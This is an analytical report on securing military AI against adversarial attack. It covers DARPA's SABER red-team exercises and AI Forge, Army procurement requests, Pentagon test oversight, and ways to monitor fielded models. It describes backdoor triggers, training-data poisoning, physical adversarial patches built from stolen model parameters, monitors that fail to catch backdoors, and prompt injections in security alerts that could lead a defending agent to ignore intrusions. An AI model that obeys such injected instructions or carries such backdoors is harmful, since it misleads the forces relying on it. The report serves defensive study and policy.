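Models can memorise passages from their training data and repeat them, as the open model did with propaganda, so one trained on classified documents could disclose them to any user who asked the right question. Its owners would have to restrict it to people cleared for everything in its training set, or accept that some secrets will reach people who aren't cleared to see them.

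### How one agent's error reaches others

In the ship case, the second use of AI started from the output of the first and repeated its mistake in a format that commanders are used to trusting. Agents that hand work to one another can pass along a mistake in this way many times, with nobody reading the steps between. If each of ten agents in a chain is right 99 percent of the time and none catches another's errors, the final product is right only about 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰).

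Errors can also fan out. Suppose each agent's output goes to k other agents, and an agent that reads a false claim repeats it with probability p. After n rounds, the expected number of agents repeating it is

(p × k)ⁿ

If every output goes to five agents and 40 percent of them repeat a false claim, each repetition leads to two more. This multiplier of 2 means that about 1,000 agents are repeating the claim after ten rounds. If checks cut the share to 15 percent, the multiplier falls to 0.75 and the claim dies out. These numbers are invented and the formula ignores agents that hear the same claim twice, but the example suggests that imperfect checks between agents can be enough to stop a false claim from spreading. An injected instruction can spread the same way when agents copy it into shared notes or messages that other agents read.

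Agents check one another best when they fail in different ways. Ten copies of the same model will tend to be fooled by the same injection, so their agreement is little better evidence than one copy's answer. GenAI.mil now offers models from three companies, and a second company's model might catch an error that the first one missed. That advantage shrinks if all three models use the same search results or were trained on the same web archive. A useful checker would go back to the original source, such as the ship's manifest, without first seeing the other model's answer.

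## How can a military tell whether a system is safe enough to field?

None of the defences covered so far stops every attack, so a military has to decide whether a system that an enemy can still fool is good enough to use. Armed forces normally decide this through trials, but trials reveal less about a learned model than about a rifle or a radio, particularly when an enemy is looking for inputs that the testers never tried.

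### What a clean test record shows

Suppose testers run a detector on 300 randomly chosen scenes and it makes no serious mistake. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The testers look for the largest p that would still give a clean run 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099

Testers who run 300 trials without a failure can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. For n failure-free trials the limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failure-free trials. If one trial fails, the testers need about 470 trials, instead of 300, to support the 1 percent claim.

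The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Three hundred frames from one flight are not independent, so they may provide little more evidence than one trial. An overall figure can also hide a weakness in rare conditions. If only 3 of the 300 scenes had snow, success in all three is compatible with a failure rate in snow of up to 63 percent. The result also applies to only one version of the model, so a team that retrains its detector every month has to restart the count each time.

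A failure rate measured on random scenes does not hold when an enemy can choose the scenes. Suppose a detector has a backdoor that makes it miss any vehicle with an orange square on its roof. If such a vehicle appears in one ordinary scene in a million, a test of 300 random scenes has a 0.03 percent chance of including one. The testers would correctly report a very low failure rate, and the enemy would then hide all its launchers from the detector by painting orange squares on them.

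Testers can look for such weaknesses by attacking the system themselves, but the arithmetic doesn't apply to those tests. If a red team tries 300 attacks and all of them fail, the enemy's success rate could still be above 1 percent, because the enemy's next attack isn't a random draw from the attacks the red team thought of. The result shows only that people with a certain amount of skill, time and access did not succeed.

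### Why nobody can trace a learned model to its requirements

Engineers who certify aircraft software rely on a second kind of evidence, traceability. They link each requirement to a part of the design, the code that implements it and the tests that exercise that code. If the landing gear must not retract on the ground, for example, a reviewer can find the lines responsible for meeting that requirement and check what they do in each case. Reviewers can also trace code back to requirements. A line that serves no requirement is suspect, so they have some chance of finding a function that somebody secretly added.

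A learned model's code is easy to trace but explains almost nothing about its behaviour, because it multiplies and adds numbers just as it would in a model that recognises cats. The behaviour depends on the parameters, and nobody can identify the ones that carry out "report armoured vehicles in snow" or any that serve no requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests have run doesn't help either, because a single picture passes through nearly every line and can bring coverage close to 100 percent.

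Developers can trace requirements to data instead. If a system must work below freezing, they can list the training pictures taken in such weather and the separate pictures they used for testing. That would expose the missing cold-weather data in the National Academies' example. But it shows only that the developers dealt with the requirement, not that the model learned what they intended. It also gives a reviewer no way to find behaviour that nobody specified. The US Army has asked companies for new certification methods.

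### The National Academies' advice of 2023

The National Academies committee that advised the US Air Force accepted that testers would never find everything, and proposed dividing the work among testing, network security and red teams. Testing on held-back data would reveal attacks that lower a model's overall performance. Network security would keep enemies away from the data and stop them from querying the model. Red teams would look for new attacks, and testers would then check each system against those attacks.

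The committee wanted red teams to study two kinds of enemy in particular: those who use only camouflage, concealment and deception without ever getting into a computer, and those who break into one first and then attack the AI. The committee also found that researchers did not understand well how attacks affect people and AI working together. This gap is serious for a system like Maven, whose safety depends on people catching its mistakes.

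Its first recommendation was that the Air Force fund research into how much performance a model loses when developers make it more resistant to known and new attacks under operational conditions. The research was also to include ways for people to intervene and keep a system working during an attack.

The second was to apply "zero trust" to every Air Force system that uses AI. In a zero-trust network, software checks the identity and permissions of each user, device and program at every step, even those already inside the network. The Pentagon was then using the approach only for its general computer networks. The committee thought it could cover "much, if not all" of the ways to attack an AI system. That seems too optimistic, because such checks, like signatures, can't reveal that a genuine picture shows a disguised truck.

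The committee acknowledged a conflict in the advice. Keeping training data and field networks apart limits how far an intruder can spread, but it slows the updates a detector needs when the enemy changes its paint.

### DARPA's SABER programme

The Pentagon has long had procedures for testing whether hackers can break into a weapon. In March 2025 DARPA concluded that the Pentagon had no equivalent for testing whether an enemy could fool the weapon's AI, and launched a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). According to DARPA's *SABER* page, attacks on AI had "not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so the risk to fielded systems was largely unknown.

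Researchers had already tried attacks outdoors, with Du's printed car roofs and RAND's Jeep, but they had full knowledge of the detectors. In *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), DARPA raises the same objection to most earlier demonstrations, in which researchers controlled the data and could see inside the AI. The agency treats such results as an upper bound on what an enemy could achieve and wants to know how close a real attack can get.

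Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER, told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model. His 2025 slides for prospective contractors, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, mark eight places where an enemy could act, from the landscape that supplies the training pictures, through the sensors, data links and training database, to the model in the field.

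The call for proposals, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), sets out two exercises against systems that already exist.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | Ground vehicle driving itself across rough terrain to a set point | Helicopter-style drones on reconnaissance or strike missions |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal cameras, satellite positioning, lidar and radar | Cameras and possibly thermal cameras |
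| What the red team tries to reduce | The vehicle's average speed | The share of missions that succeed |
| Planned months | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |

Each exercise consists of four experiments of about a week each, held in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. The red team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, which gives a baseline, and then adds new tools from the contractors.

The red team may combine physical, cyber and electronic attacks with attacks on the AI. For example, it might hack into a vehicle to copy the model's parameters, use them to calculate a patch, print the patch on glare-resistant material and place it beside the route. DARPA calls a sequence like this an AI kill chain. The team might also break into the training data store and poison the data so that the model fails in one kind of terrain but still does well on the test range. It may use hacking or radio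 interference only to affect the AI. It may alter the model so that the vehicle steers badly, but it may not take over the steering directly, because that would test ordinary computer security.

DARPA's plan gives the red team no passwords, planted backdoors or model parameters in advance. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the exercises will compare white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. "Hidden-box" presumably means that the team can't query the model at all. This comparison could be one of the programme's most useful results, because RAND and the National Academies had reached different views on how far secrecy protects a model, and neither had tested a complete military system.

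DARPA scores the red team with a formula:

effectiveness = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the weights θ add up to 1. DARPA wants the score to be 10 percent above the baseline in the second experiment, 20 percent in the third and 40 percent in the fourth.

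Suppose an attack halves a vehicle's speed, so P is 0.5, while T and C are both 0.4. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the score is 1/0.45, or 2.2. If the team then finds a quicker and cheaper way to mount the same attack, lowering T and C to 0.14, the score rises 41 percent to 3.1 and meets the final target, although the vehicle is no slower than before. A quicker and cheaper attack is a more serious threat, so the formula makes sense as a measure of the red team, but it doesn't show whether the vehicle is safe enough to field. To judge that, a commander needs the three quantities separately and a decision about how much loss of speed is tolerable.

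DARPA told SABER bidders that it was not interested in defences, though the red team will share what it learns with the systems' developers. The programme also excludes language models, and its plan assumes that vehicles operate singly, not in swarms. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was already red-teaming language models but neglecting the older kinds of machine learning used on the battlefield.

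DARPA awarded BAE Systems $3.9 million in February 2026 (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million the same month (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). In May, the software company Kitware announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests (Kitware, 2026).

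If the 24 months began with the February awards, the first exercise started around June 2026 and will end around February 2027, and drone tests will follow from March to November. No results were public by early December 2026, but this is weak evidence of how the tests are going, because contractors need DARPA's approval to publish and attendees need a secret clearance.

Soldiers may receive the vehicles before they receive the red team's results. One bidder, in a question to DARPA, assumed that the ground vehicle would come from RACER, the agency's programme for off-road driving, and DARPA did not correct this in its answer. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes an exercise in mid-October 2026 in which four RACER vehicles searched a range in Kentucky for simulated enemies, with a person approving each shot. The testers considered the vehicles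 ready for deployment. It is not publicly known whether SABER's red team has tried to fool them.

### Pentagon testing since 2025

Congress created an independent test office in the Pentagon in 1983, after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an air-defence gun failed embarrassingly in tests, according to POGO's *Fact Sheet*. The armed services carry out most trials themselves, and the office, run by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether those trials are realistic and what they prove. A Pentagon directive of January 2023, which the National Academies quote, also requires the office to judge whether autonomous weapons under its oversight have passed realistic tests that include enemy action. DARPA named the office first among the intended users of SABER's tools.

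Two months after DARPA published that answer, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) summarises an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress. According to the audit, Hegseth reduced the authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) gives a smaller drop, from 94 employees to 45, including service members. The starting figures differ at least partly because authorised posts can be vacant. Staffing had recovered to 45 posts by September 2025, according to the GAO audit.

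The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Not all of that drop is a loss of scrutiny, because some programmes had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. It is more worrying for AI that the office was following only 15 of roughly 110 projects on a fast-track route that skips some of the usual steps. Staff told GAO they had taken on programmes outside their expertise and lacked specialists in electronic warfare, one of the four kinds of attack that SABER combines.

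Hegseth justified the cuts by arguing that the office duplicated other work and slowed things down. In a memo quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", and he projected savings of $300 million a year. He later argued that accepting more risk in buying weapons would reduce the risk in fighting, which is reasonable when delivering a weapon late also leads to deaths.

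Former officials who spoke to Defense One thought the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety, while others warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* about losing independent oversight. GAO's summary of its audit, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), credits the reorganisation with streamlining some processes but concludes that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle. GAO identified a higher risk that faulty weapons would reach troops but did not find a case in which one had.

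The office's director, Amy Henninger, also restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports on July 30, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The department explained that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of US weaknesses. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, objected that publication helps to get dangerous faults fixed.

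The department's worry is plausible for AI, since a published list of what confuses a target recogniser would save an enemy months of work. But outsiders have repeatedly broken defences that their designers thought were sound. The Pentagon could withhold the details of an attack and still publish whether a red team had tested a system and how the system performed.

A second GAO review, published in October 2026, looked at AI projects directly. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the auditors surveyed officials from 10 of more than 300 such projects, which included tools for identifying targets. Six had identified risks in using their systems in the field. Four said their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor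 the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to generalise from. The division that teaches the responsible AI principles had filled 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest.

### Telling an attack from a malfunction

Testing can't rule out every attack, so militaries also need to recognise attacks on systems in service. For *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (September 2026), RAND Europe researchers worked through five scenarios on behalf of the UK Foreign Office. They found that ordinary malfunctions and deliberate attacks are hard to tell apart, which creates room for miscalculation and mistrust. If a detector suddenly starts missing vehicles, the cause might be an adversarial pattern, a dirty lens, unfamiliar snow or a camera software update.

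A monitor might raise an alarm on 90 percent of missions under attack and on 2 percent of the others. Over 10,000 missions, if the enemy attacks 1 in 200, the monitor produces 45 true alarms and 199 false ones, so only 18 percent of alarms indicate an attack. If the enemy attacks 1 in 10, the same monitor produces 900 true alarms and 180 false ones, so 83 percent do.

Nobody knows the real rate of attack, so officials have to estimate it. In a crisis they will probably estimate high, and may mistake a dirty lens for a hostile act. In a quiet period they may dismiss a real attack as a fault. A better monitor helps, but with these numbers an official's prior belief about the rate of attack affects the conclusion more than the alarm does.

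Engineers can narrow down the cause of a failure by running the fielded model on a stored set of reference pictures. If its answers have changed, the model or the computer has changed, and comparing the model file's hash with that of the signed original will show whether the file was altered. If the answers are the same, the cause lies in what the sensors are recording. A dirty lens should affect everything in view, so deception becomes more likely if the detector misses enemy trucks but still finds friendly ones of a similar type in the same weather. These checks don't identify a backdoor that was already in the model when its owner signed it.

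Even clear proof of an attack may not show who was responsible. RAND says the techniques are spreading to non-state groups, which widens the list of suspects. The most dangerous case it found involves command and communication systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An attacker who meant to disrupt only the conventional side could appear to be disabling the nuclear side. These findings come from scenarios, so they show how a misjudgement could happen but not how likely it is.

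### Monitoring, fallback and response

The National Academies recommend a monitor outside the model that compares the model's output with preset limits and takes control if the output exceeds them. For a vehicle, the limits might be a maximum speed near obstacles or a maximum difference between lidar and camera readings. Since testers can't try every trigger, the Academies suggest that they plant their own backdoor, trigger it and check that the monitor detects it.

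A detector is harder to monitor than a vehicle, because when it misses a launcher, its output looks the same as it would for empty ground. A unit can check it by regularly flying it over friendly vehicles whose positions are known. Suppose a healthy detector finds 90 percent of them. If the unit investigates whenever the detector misses 6 or more out of 20, about 1 percent of checks on a healthy detector will raise a false alarm. If the detection rate has fallen to 60 percent, each check has about an 87 percent chance of catching the problem. This method works for problems caused by dirt, faults and general poisoning, but it won't reveal a backdoor, because the friendly vehicles don't carry the enemy's trigger.

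After an alarm, the system needs a fallback. A vehicle can slow down, rely on a different sensor or hand control to a person. The National Academies also suggest considering "battle reserve" models, which a military would keep unused until a war so that the enemy could not study them.

An enemy can exploit a fallback too. If a vehicle slows down whenever it detects a possible attack, the enemy only has to trigger that response, which would count as a red-team success by SABER's measure. Falling back on people requires enough trained people, so an army corps that has come to rely on Maven and a small staff can't quickly return to the old method.

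Responding to a suspected attack would involve many organisations. The operator has to switch to the fallback and save the raw sensor data, and the commander has to decide whether other units should stop using the same model. The programme office and the contractor, who may be the only ones with the training records, then look for the cause. If they retrain the model, testers have to approve it again. Intelligence agencies try to find out who was responsible, and political leaders decide whether to accuse anyone.

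RAND's advice mostly concerns that last, political stage. Its researchers want governments to share incident reports with allies, agree in advance on red lines and responses, and have channels for talking to an adversary before either side acts on a mistaken accusation. They also recommend a review after every significant incident, which depends on a decision to keep records made long before the attack. If a drone overwrites its video after each flight, reviewers will have no video to examine.

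## What has government said it needs from technology firms?

Armed forces buy much of their AI, so when a model fails in the field, a company may hold the training records and employ the only engineers who can repair it. US officials have asked companies for help for several years. Their most concrete early request was for a record of how each model was made. The Army withdrew that request after companies objected. In 2026 DARPA turned to universities for some of the work, arguing that companies have too little commercial reason to do it.

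### The appeals of 2024

In February 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told technology experts at a Washington conference, "We really need your help." According to The Washington Times (2024), Martell admitted that the department had been "too quiet" about its problems. He promised to open more government data to companies within a year and to seat developers beside the people who would use their tools. He also wanted new tools for testing AI.

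Martell's appeal was about adopting and testing AI in general, and his reported remarks don't mention poisoning. But he also thought the Pentagon should pay companies for models and rely less on its own. A department that does this needs a way to check models it didn't build and whose training data it has never seen.

That spring, Jennifer Swanson, then the Army's deputy assistant secretary for data, engineering and software, warned that any commercial language model that learns from the internet "is poisoned today" (Breaking Defense, *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*). She didn't think the Army's own data was poisoned. She thought language models were "fixable", because the military could train one on verified data inside a secure network. She worried more about the older kinds of model that soldiers would use to make decisions in battle.

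The audit of Common Crawl found propaganda in public training data, but that is not evidence that every commercial model contains a planted backdoor, and Swanson offered no such evidence. The Pentagon also took a different approach from the one she recommended when it gave staff access to commercial models through GenAI.mil.

The Army was setting up Project Linchpin, a secure system for training, testing and updating models, but Swanson also said it did not fully know how to do this. The Army had asked "probably a hundred different companies" how they did it and, according to her, they had no good answer. She hoped for some answers within a year or two.

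### The record the Army gave up

Software companies often give customers a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. If someone later finds a flaw in one component, each customer can check whether it is affected. The Army wanted an equivalent for AI. *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes the proposed contents: a list of software components; a description of the model's design, settings, training data and intended use; and a history of where the data came from.

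Companies objected that this would expose their intellectual property. Young Bang, a senior Army acquisition official, called the record "critical" in August 2023 but had dropped it by April 2024. Breaking Defense reported that the Army would ask for a much less detailed "summary card", which Bang compared to a baseball card with "certain stats about the algorithm". The Army decided to build up its own testing instead.

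Testing is a poor substitute for this record because it will probably miss a backdoor and can't show which models were trained on data from a source that later proves dishonest.

The companies' concern was reasonable, though, and a leaked record could also help an enemy. In RAND's small image test, attacks worked somewhat better when the attacker had the training data and the model's design. A description of the data alone would probably help less. The Army could have limited both risks by letting only a few cleared inspectors see the full record.

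### DefendAI, Break AI and Counter AI

The Army next planned to match security checks to the level of danger. Breaking Defense's *DefendAI* (2024) describes the first version of the plan, which Bang and Swanson presented in May. Weapons and tactical networks would get extensive tests and defences tailored to each use, accounting software would get standard ones, and isolated internal systems would get only light checks. Bang asked companies for products that could carry out these checks, preferably automatically, and for advice on the plan itself. DefenseScoop (2024) had reported in April that Bang wanted the plan to address data poisoning, injections and adversarial text attacks.

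The Army followed with a formal request on July 31. By then it had listed about 30 kinds of risk or attack and about 60 controls, according to Federal News Network's *Army wraps up 100-day sprint, plots next steps for AI*. The request asked vendors to point out gaps and share what they had learned about securing AI.

In December, *The Calculus of Caution* (Swanson, 2024) described the result as a toolkit, still being built, that programme managers could use to assess their own systems. Self-assessment would be quick, but a manager under pressure to deliver a system has a reason to rate its risks low. Swanson added that her office wanted ways to find and remove poisoned examples in large public datasets and to detect backdoors before deployment.

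The Army announced two more efforts in August 2024. One of them, Break AI, was about testing. Bang asked how the Army could test systems whose behaviour it could not predict, and wanted companies to supply testing tools and feedback. Swanson's stated goal, in Breaking Defense's *Break and counter* (2024), was to be "totally confident" that models would give soldiers the right answer, but no amount of testing can provide total confidence.

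Counter AI was meant to protect the Army's own models from attack and to find ways to defeat the enemy's. Swanson said it focused on deliberate threats, while DefendAI dealt more with problems that come with any outside company's model. Looking for ways to defeat enemy models made the work more sensitive, and she warned that the Army would not publish everything it learned because it did not want to tell adversaries how it would counter them.

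No results from either effort appear to be public. The work was meant to feed into Project Linchpin, which was due for changes by October 2025. Minadeo (2025) reported in *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances* that the Army planned to rename the project and fold it into its next battlefield network. The general in charge did not expect the Army to abandon the capability. Secrecy may explain the lack of results, but the Army asked companies several of the same questions again in 2026, which suggests it still lacked good answers.

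### DARPA's case for AI Forge

DARPA launched the AI Forge research programme on June 1, 2026, with the National Science Foundation and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its roadmap, DARPA's *AI Forge*, says that military AI has to work where mistakes kill, act faster than people can supervise it, connect securely to old equipment and pass strict certification. DARPA argues that the resulting problems "lack immediate commercial payoff", so companies neglect them and they stay underfunded. In a talk that August, the programme's manager said, "The market will not solve this organically" (Marge (2026), in *Frontier AI for National Security*).

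DARPA drew the list of problems partly from a January 2026 workshop attended by eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. DARPA says the participants reached a consensus. The roadmap doesn't name the companies or describe any disagreements, and the companies stood to gain from research that others would pay for, so their agreement is weak evidence that the market had failed.

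Under the plan, university teams do the research, and the AI companies provide computing power and credits for using their models. Companies also help to choose projects, according to Marge's slides. In return, they get early software, intellectual property and access to talented researchers. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* programme page, they can also help to shape how the government verifies future AI systems. The offer is attractive, but it gives companies some influence over the standards their own products may later have to meet.

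Model credits will be more useful for some problems than others. A team studying prompt injection can learn a lot by sending a commercial model thousands of prompts. Research on poisoned training data depends much more on computing power than on credits, because the team needs to train models itself, with and without the poison, as Souly and colleagues did 72 times. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the website for the programme's participants, says the first round offers cloud access and no self-hosted models. If the cloud services don't reveal parameters, teams won't be able to use methods such as Microsoft's backdoor scanner on the companies' own models.

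AI Forge projects are fairly small. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, anticipated projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, not counting computing. A Pentagon announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, lists $40 million for AI Forge. Even if all of that went to projects at the cap, it would pay for only 26, to cover 15 research challenges.

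By August 2026, 129 universities and other institutions had joined, but no project had started. The website listed government sponsors and universities as participants but no AI companies. Companies may have made private commitments, but the public record doesn't show how much computing power they have promised.

### What DARPA wants researchers to solve

Five of the 15 challenges concern robustness, the first being poisoned training data. DARPA calls guaranteeing the integrity of data collected from across the internet "likely intractable", and notes that a small, constant number of planted files can create a backdoor. It therefore wants researchers to assume that some poisoned data will get through and to limit its effects. They might prove a limit on how much any part of the data can influence a model, find training methods that resist poisoning, or detect a backdoor from the model's behaviour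 without finding the poisoned files.

This is a sensible response to the evidence, but proofs will be difficult. The existing voting method requires far too many models to protect a large language model, so a proof that takes less computation would be a real advance.

The second challenge concerns attackers who learn by interacting with a system. DARPA expects some of them to be AI programs that send thousands of probes a second. It wants defences that recognise probing, respond in proportion to the risk and make each attack require more resources, while keeping the system usable. That last condition matters because an enemy could otherwise exploit the countermeasures.

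The third concerns groups of AI agents. DARPA wants communication rules that keep a group working even if an enemy controls some of its members, and ways to find and isolate those members. The simplest rule is voting. If five agents vote and an enemy controls two, the other three can outvote them. But voting can fail if all five are copies of one model, because one planted document may fool them all.

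The fourth need is to protect systems that keep learning from new data. DARPA holds that the benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks, because periodic retraining is often too slow for a changing battlefield. It asks for ways to tell an ordinary distribution shift from planted data, remove bad examples without retraining the whole model, and prevent slow poisoning. Telling a shift from planted data may be impossible from the data alone, as in the example of launchers under netting. Researchers can make more progress on limiting the damage, whatever the cause.

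The fifth is to create tests that certifying officials can rely on. DARPA wants agreed definitions of attacks, common measures of performance against adaptive attackers, and ways to turn a red team's findings into tests that others can repeat. These could help expose defences that look strong until someone attacks them properly. But once a test becomes standard, developers may tune their models to pass it, so red teams would have to keep adding new attacks.

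DARPA lists a related challenge, provenance, under AI control. It wants a verifiable record of an AI system from training to deployment, including any code or training data that other AI systems produced. A user should be able to find out what is running, which parts a person wrote, what has changed since the last version and how the change affects the risk. DARPA suggests digital signatures, secure stores for approved components, reproducible training, and "diff testing", which compares the behaviour of two versions.

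Diff testing can reveal common changes but will usually miss rare ones. If two versions disagree on one input in 10,000, comparing them on 1,000 random inputs has only about a 10 percent chance of finding a disagreement (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). A backdoor with a secret trigger would cause disagreements on even fewer inputs.

The proposed record resembles the bill of materials that the Army abandoned in 2024. DARPA is asking for technical ways to keep such records, but companies may still not share them. A system that let a company prove specific facts about its training data without revealing the rest would help with both problems.

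DARPA also expects teams to share their results, preferably under open-source licences. This lets outsiders look for weaknesses, and such scrutiny has exposed many bad defences, but it also gives an enemy the code. The Army chose more secrecy for Counter AI. Openness makes more sense for general methods, and secrecy for the settings and weaknesses of a particular weapon.

### The Army's requests of 2026

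In March 2026 the Army's Armaments Center at Picatinny Arsenal asked companies for ways to identify data poisoning and manipulated inputs, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning assurance* (2026). It also wanted methods for certifying that training and testing datasets are complete. No dataset can cover everything an enemy might do, so "complete" can only mean covering a stated list of conditions, such as snow, darkness and partly hidden vehicles, and someone still has to choose those conditions well.

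The Armaments Center's most unusual request was for a way to approve AI software that engineers can't trace from requirements to code. It asked for new quality measures, a new acceptance standard, and a list of all potential failures if a system behaves unexpectedly. Nobody can list every failure of a model with millions of learned parameters. A more realistic standard would combine evidence about the data, results from red teams, and limits on what the system can do when it fails. The Army will accept proposals until March 2031, which is reasonable for research but too late for the systems it is fielding now.

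The following month, the Army invited 14 senior executives to an exercise at the Pentagon. Their companies included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several security firms. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), the executives worked through an imaginary crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an adversary used AI to attack Army networks faster than people could respond. The Army asked them for existing products that could help.

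The exercise was therefore about using AI to protect networks rather than protecting AI from adversarial attacks or poisoning. In Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said the Army was at "the very nascent stage of figuring out how to defend the AI we're using".

The two problems are connected because AI that defends a network can also be attacked. Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* describes a request for agents that read security alerts, decide which are genuine, and automatically block traffic or disconnect computers. Alerts can contain text written by an attacker, such as a file name or an email subject. An instruction hidden in that text might cause the agent to ignore an intrusion or disconnect healthy computers. The Army announced its Project Griffin partners in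 October 2026, though it is unclear whether the project grew out of the exercise.

### Five kinds of request

The requests cover research, tools, evidence about data and models, information about threats, and continuing support.

| Kind of help | What officials have asked for | Public progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | University work on robustness and provenance; new ways to certify AI without traceability | AI Forge had no active projects in August; the Army's call is open until 2031 |
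| Tools | Software to test models, detect poison and defend networks | Two small contracts for vetting tools in 2023; partners chosen for Project Griffin |
| Evidence about data and models | A bill of materials, later a summary card; certified datasets | The Army withdrew the bill of materials |
| Threat information | What vendors have learned about attacks, and gaps in the Army's list of risks | The Army asked for comments in 2024 but appears to have published no findings |
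| Continuing support | Help with retraining and updating models | No clear public request for repairs after an attack |

Officials have described the research they want in much more detail than the support they want from suppliers. Bang wanted to retrain commercial models on military data in an environment the Army controls, which would make the Army less dependent on suppliers. But retraining usually requires access to a model's parameters or a service the company provides, and the Army would still need the company's help with faults from the original training. Public accounts of these requests don't specify how quickly a supplier should respond to an attack or who would pay.

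Companies and the military have to share threat information with each other. A company may see many attacks on its commercial products but none of the decoys that an army has photographed at the front. If the military keeps those photographs secret, the company can't design a defence against the decoys. Marge's slides list operationally relevant data among the things AI Forge would provide, but the programme limits its projects to fundamental research, which will probably exclude the most sensitive examples.

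### Would companies solve these problems anyway?

DARPA's market argument is plausible for vision models, because robustness has a cost that many commercial customers have no reason to pay. In Bunzel's comparison, the best ordinary model labelled 99.5 percent of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and the most robust one labelled 93.6 percent of clean pictures and 75.3 percent of attacked ones correctly. Suppose the ordinary model gets every attacked picture wrong, all errors are equally costly, and a share q of pictures has been attacked. The two models are then equally accurate when

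99.5(1 − q) = 93.6(1 − q) + 75.3q

which gives q of about 7 percent. A customer who meets fewer attacks than that is better off with the ordinary model. In the phishing investigation described earlier, even among pages that had already made the detector uncertain, only about 2 percent were adversarial examples. That was a different kind of model, so the comparison is only illustrative, but a company selling to such customers has little reason to make its model more robust. An army faces an enemy that will attack the pictures that matter most, and its errors can cost lives.

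The argument is much weaker for language models, because commercial customers face many of the same attacks as the military. A bank whose agent reads email has strong reason to want protection from prompt injection. Microsoft developed its backdoor scanner for language models, and Anthropic helped run the 250-document study. Google has to defend Gmail's spam filter against people who try to gradually shift what it classifies as spam, a problem close to DARPA's challenge on continual learning.

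Most of the robustness challenges on DARPA's list concern web-scale training data, agents and systems that keep learning, which all matter to large AI companies, so the list fits DARPA's argument poorly. It leaves out attacks that use painted vehicles, printed patches or radar reflectors, and few commercial customers need defences against those. DARPA's earlier GARD programme worked on physical patches, but it has ended, and SABER tests attacks without developing defences. Of the newer requests, the Army's March call comes closest to covering this gap.

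The lack of a good answer from Swanson's hundred companies could support either side. Customers may not have been paying for one, or nobody may have known how to build a secure AI system despite strong demand. The long record of broken defences suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. In that case, more demand alone would not produce a general solution, but public money can still help, because a company that publishes such a solution can't capture all of its value.

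Government secrecy is another reason for the gap. A company can't train a detector on classified radar images it isn't allowed to see, however much the military offers to pay. Martell's promise of more data addressed this problem, and for the systems furthest from commercial use, it may matter as much as research funding.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, worked directly with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on the 250-document study, whereas AI Forge has universities do the research with resources from companies. The British arrangement gave government researchers a partner that trains large models, and their published result matters to both civilian and military users. The RAND Europe study for the Foreign Office addressed a different need and mainly advised governments. Neither study was a request from the British armed forces to their suppliers, so they provide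 little evidence of how Britain buys military AI.

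## What must suppliers now prove, and what is in dispute?

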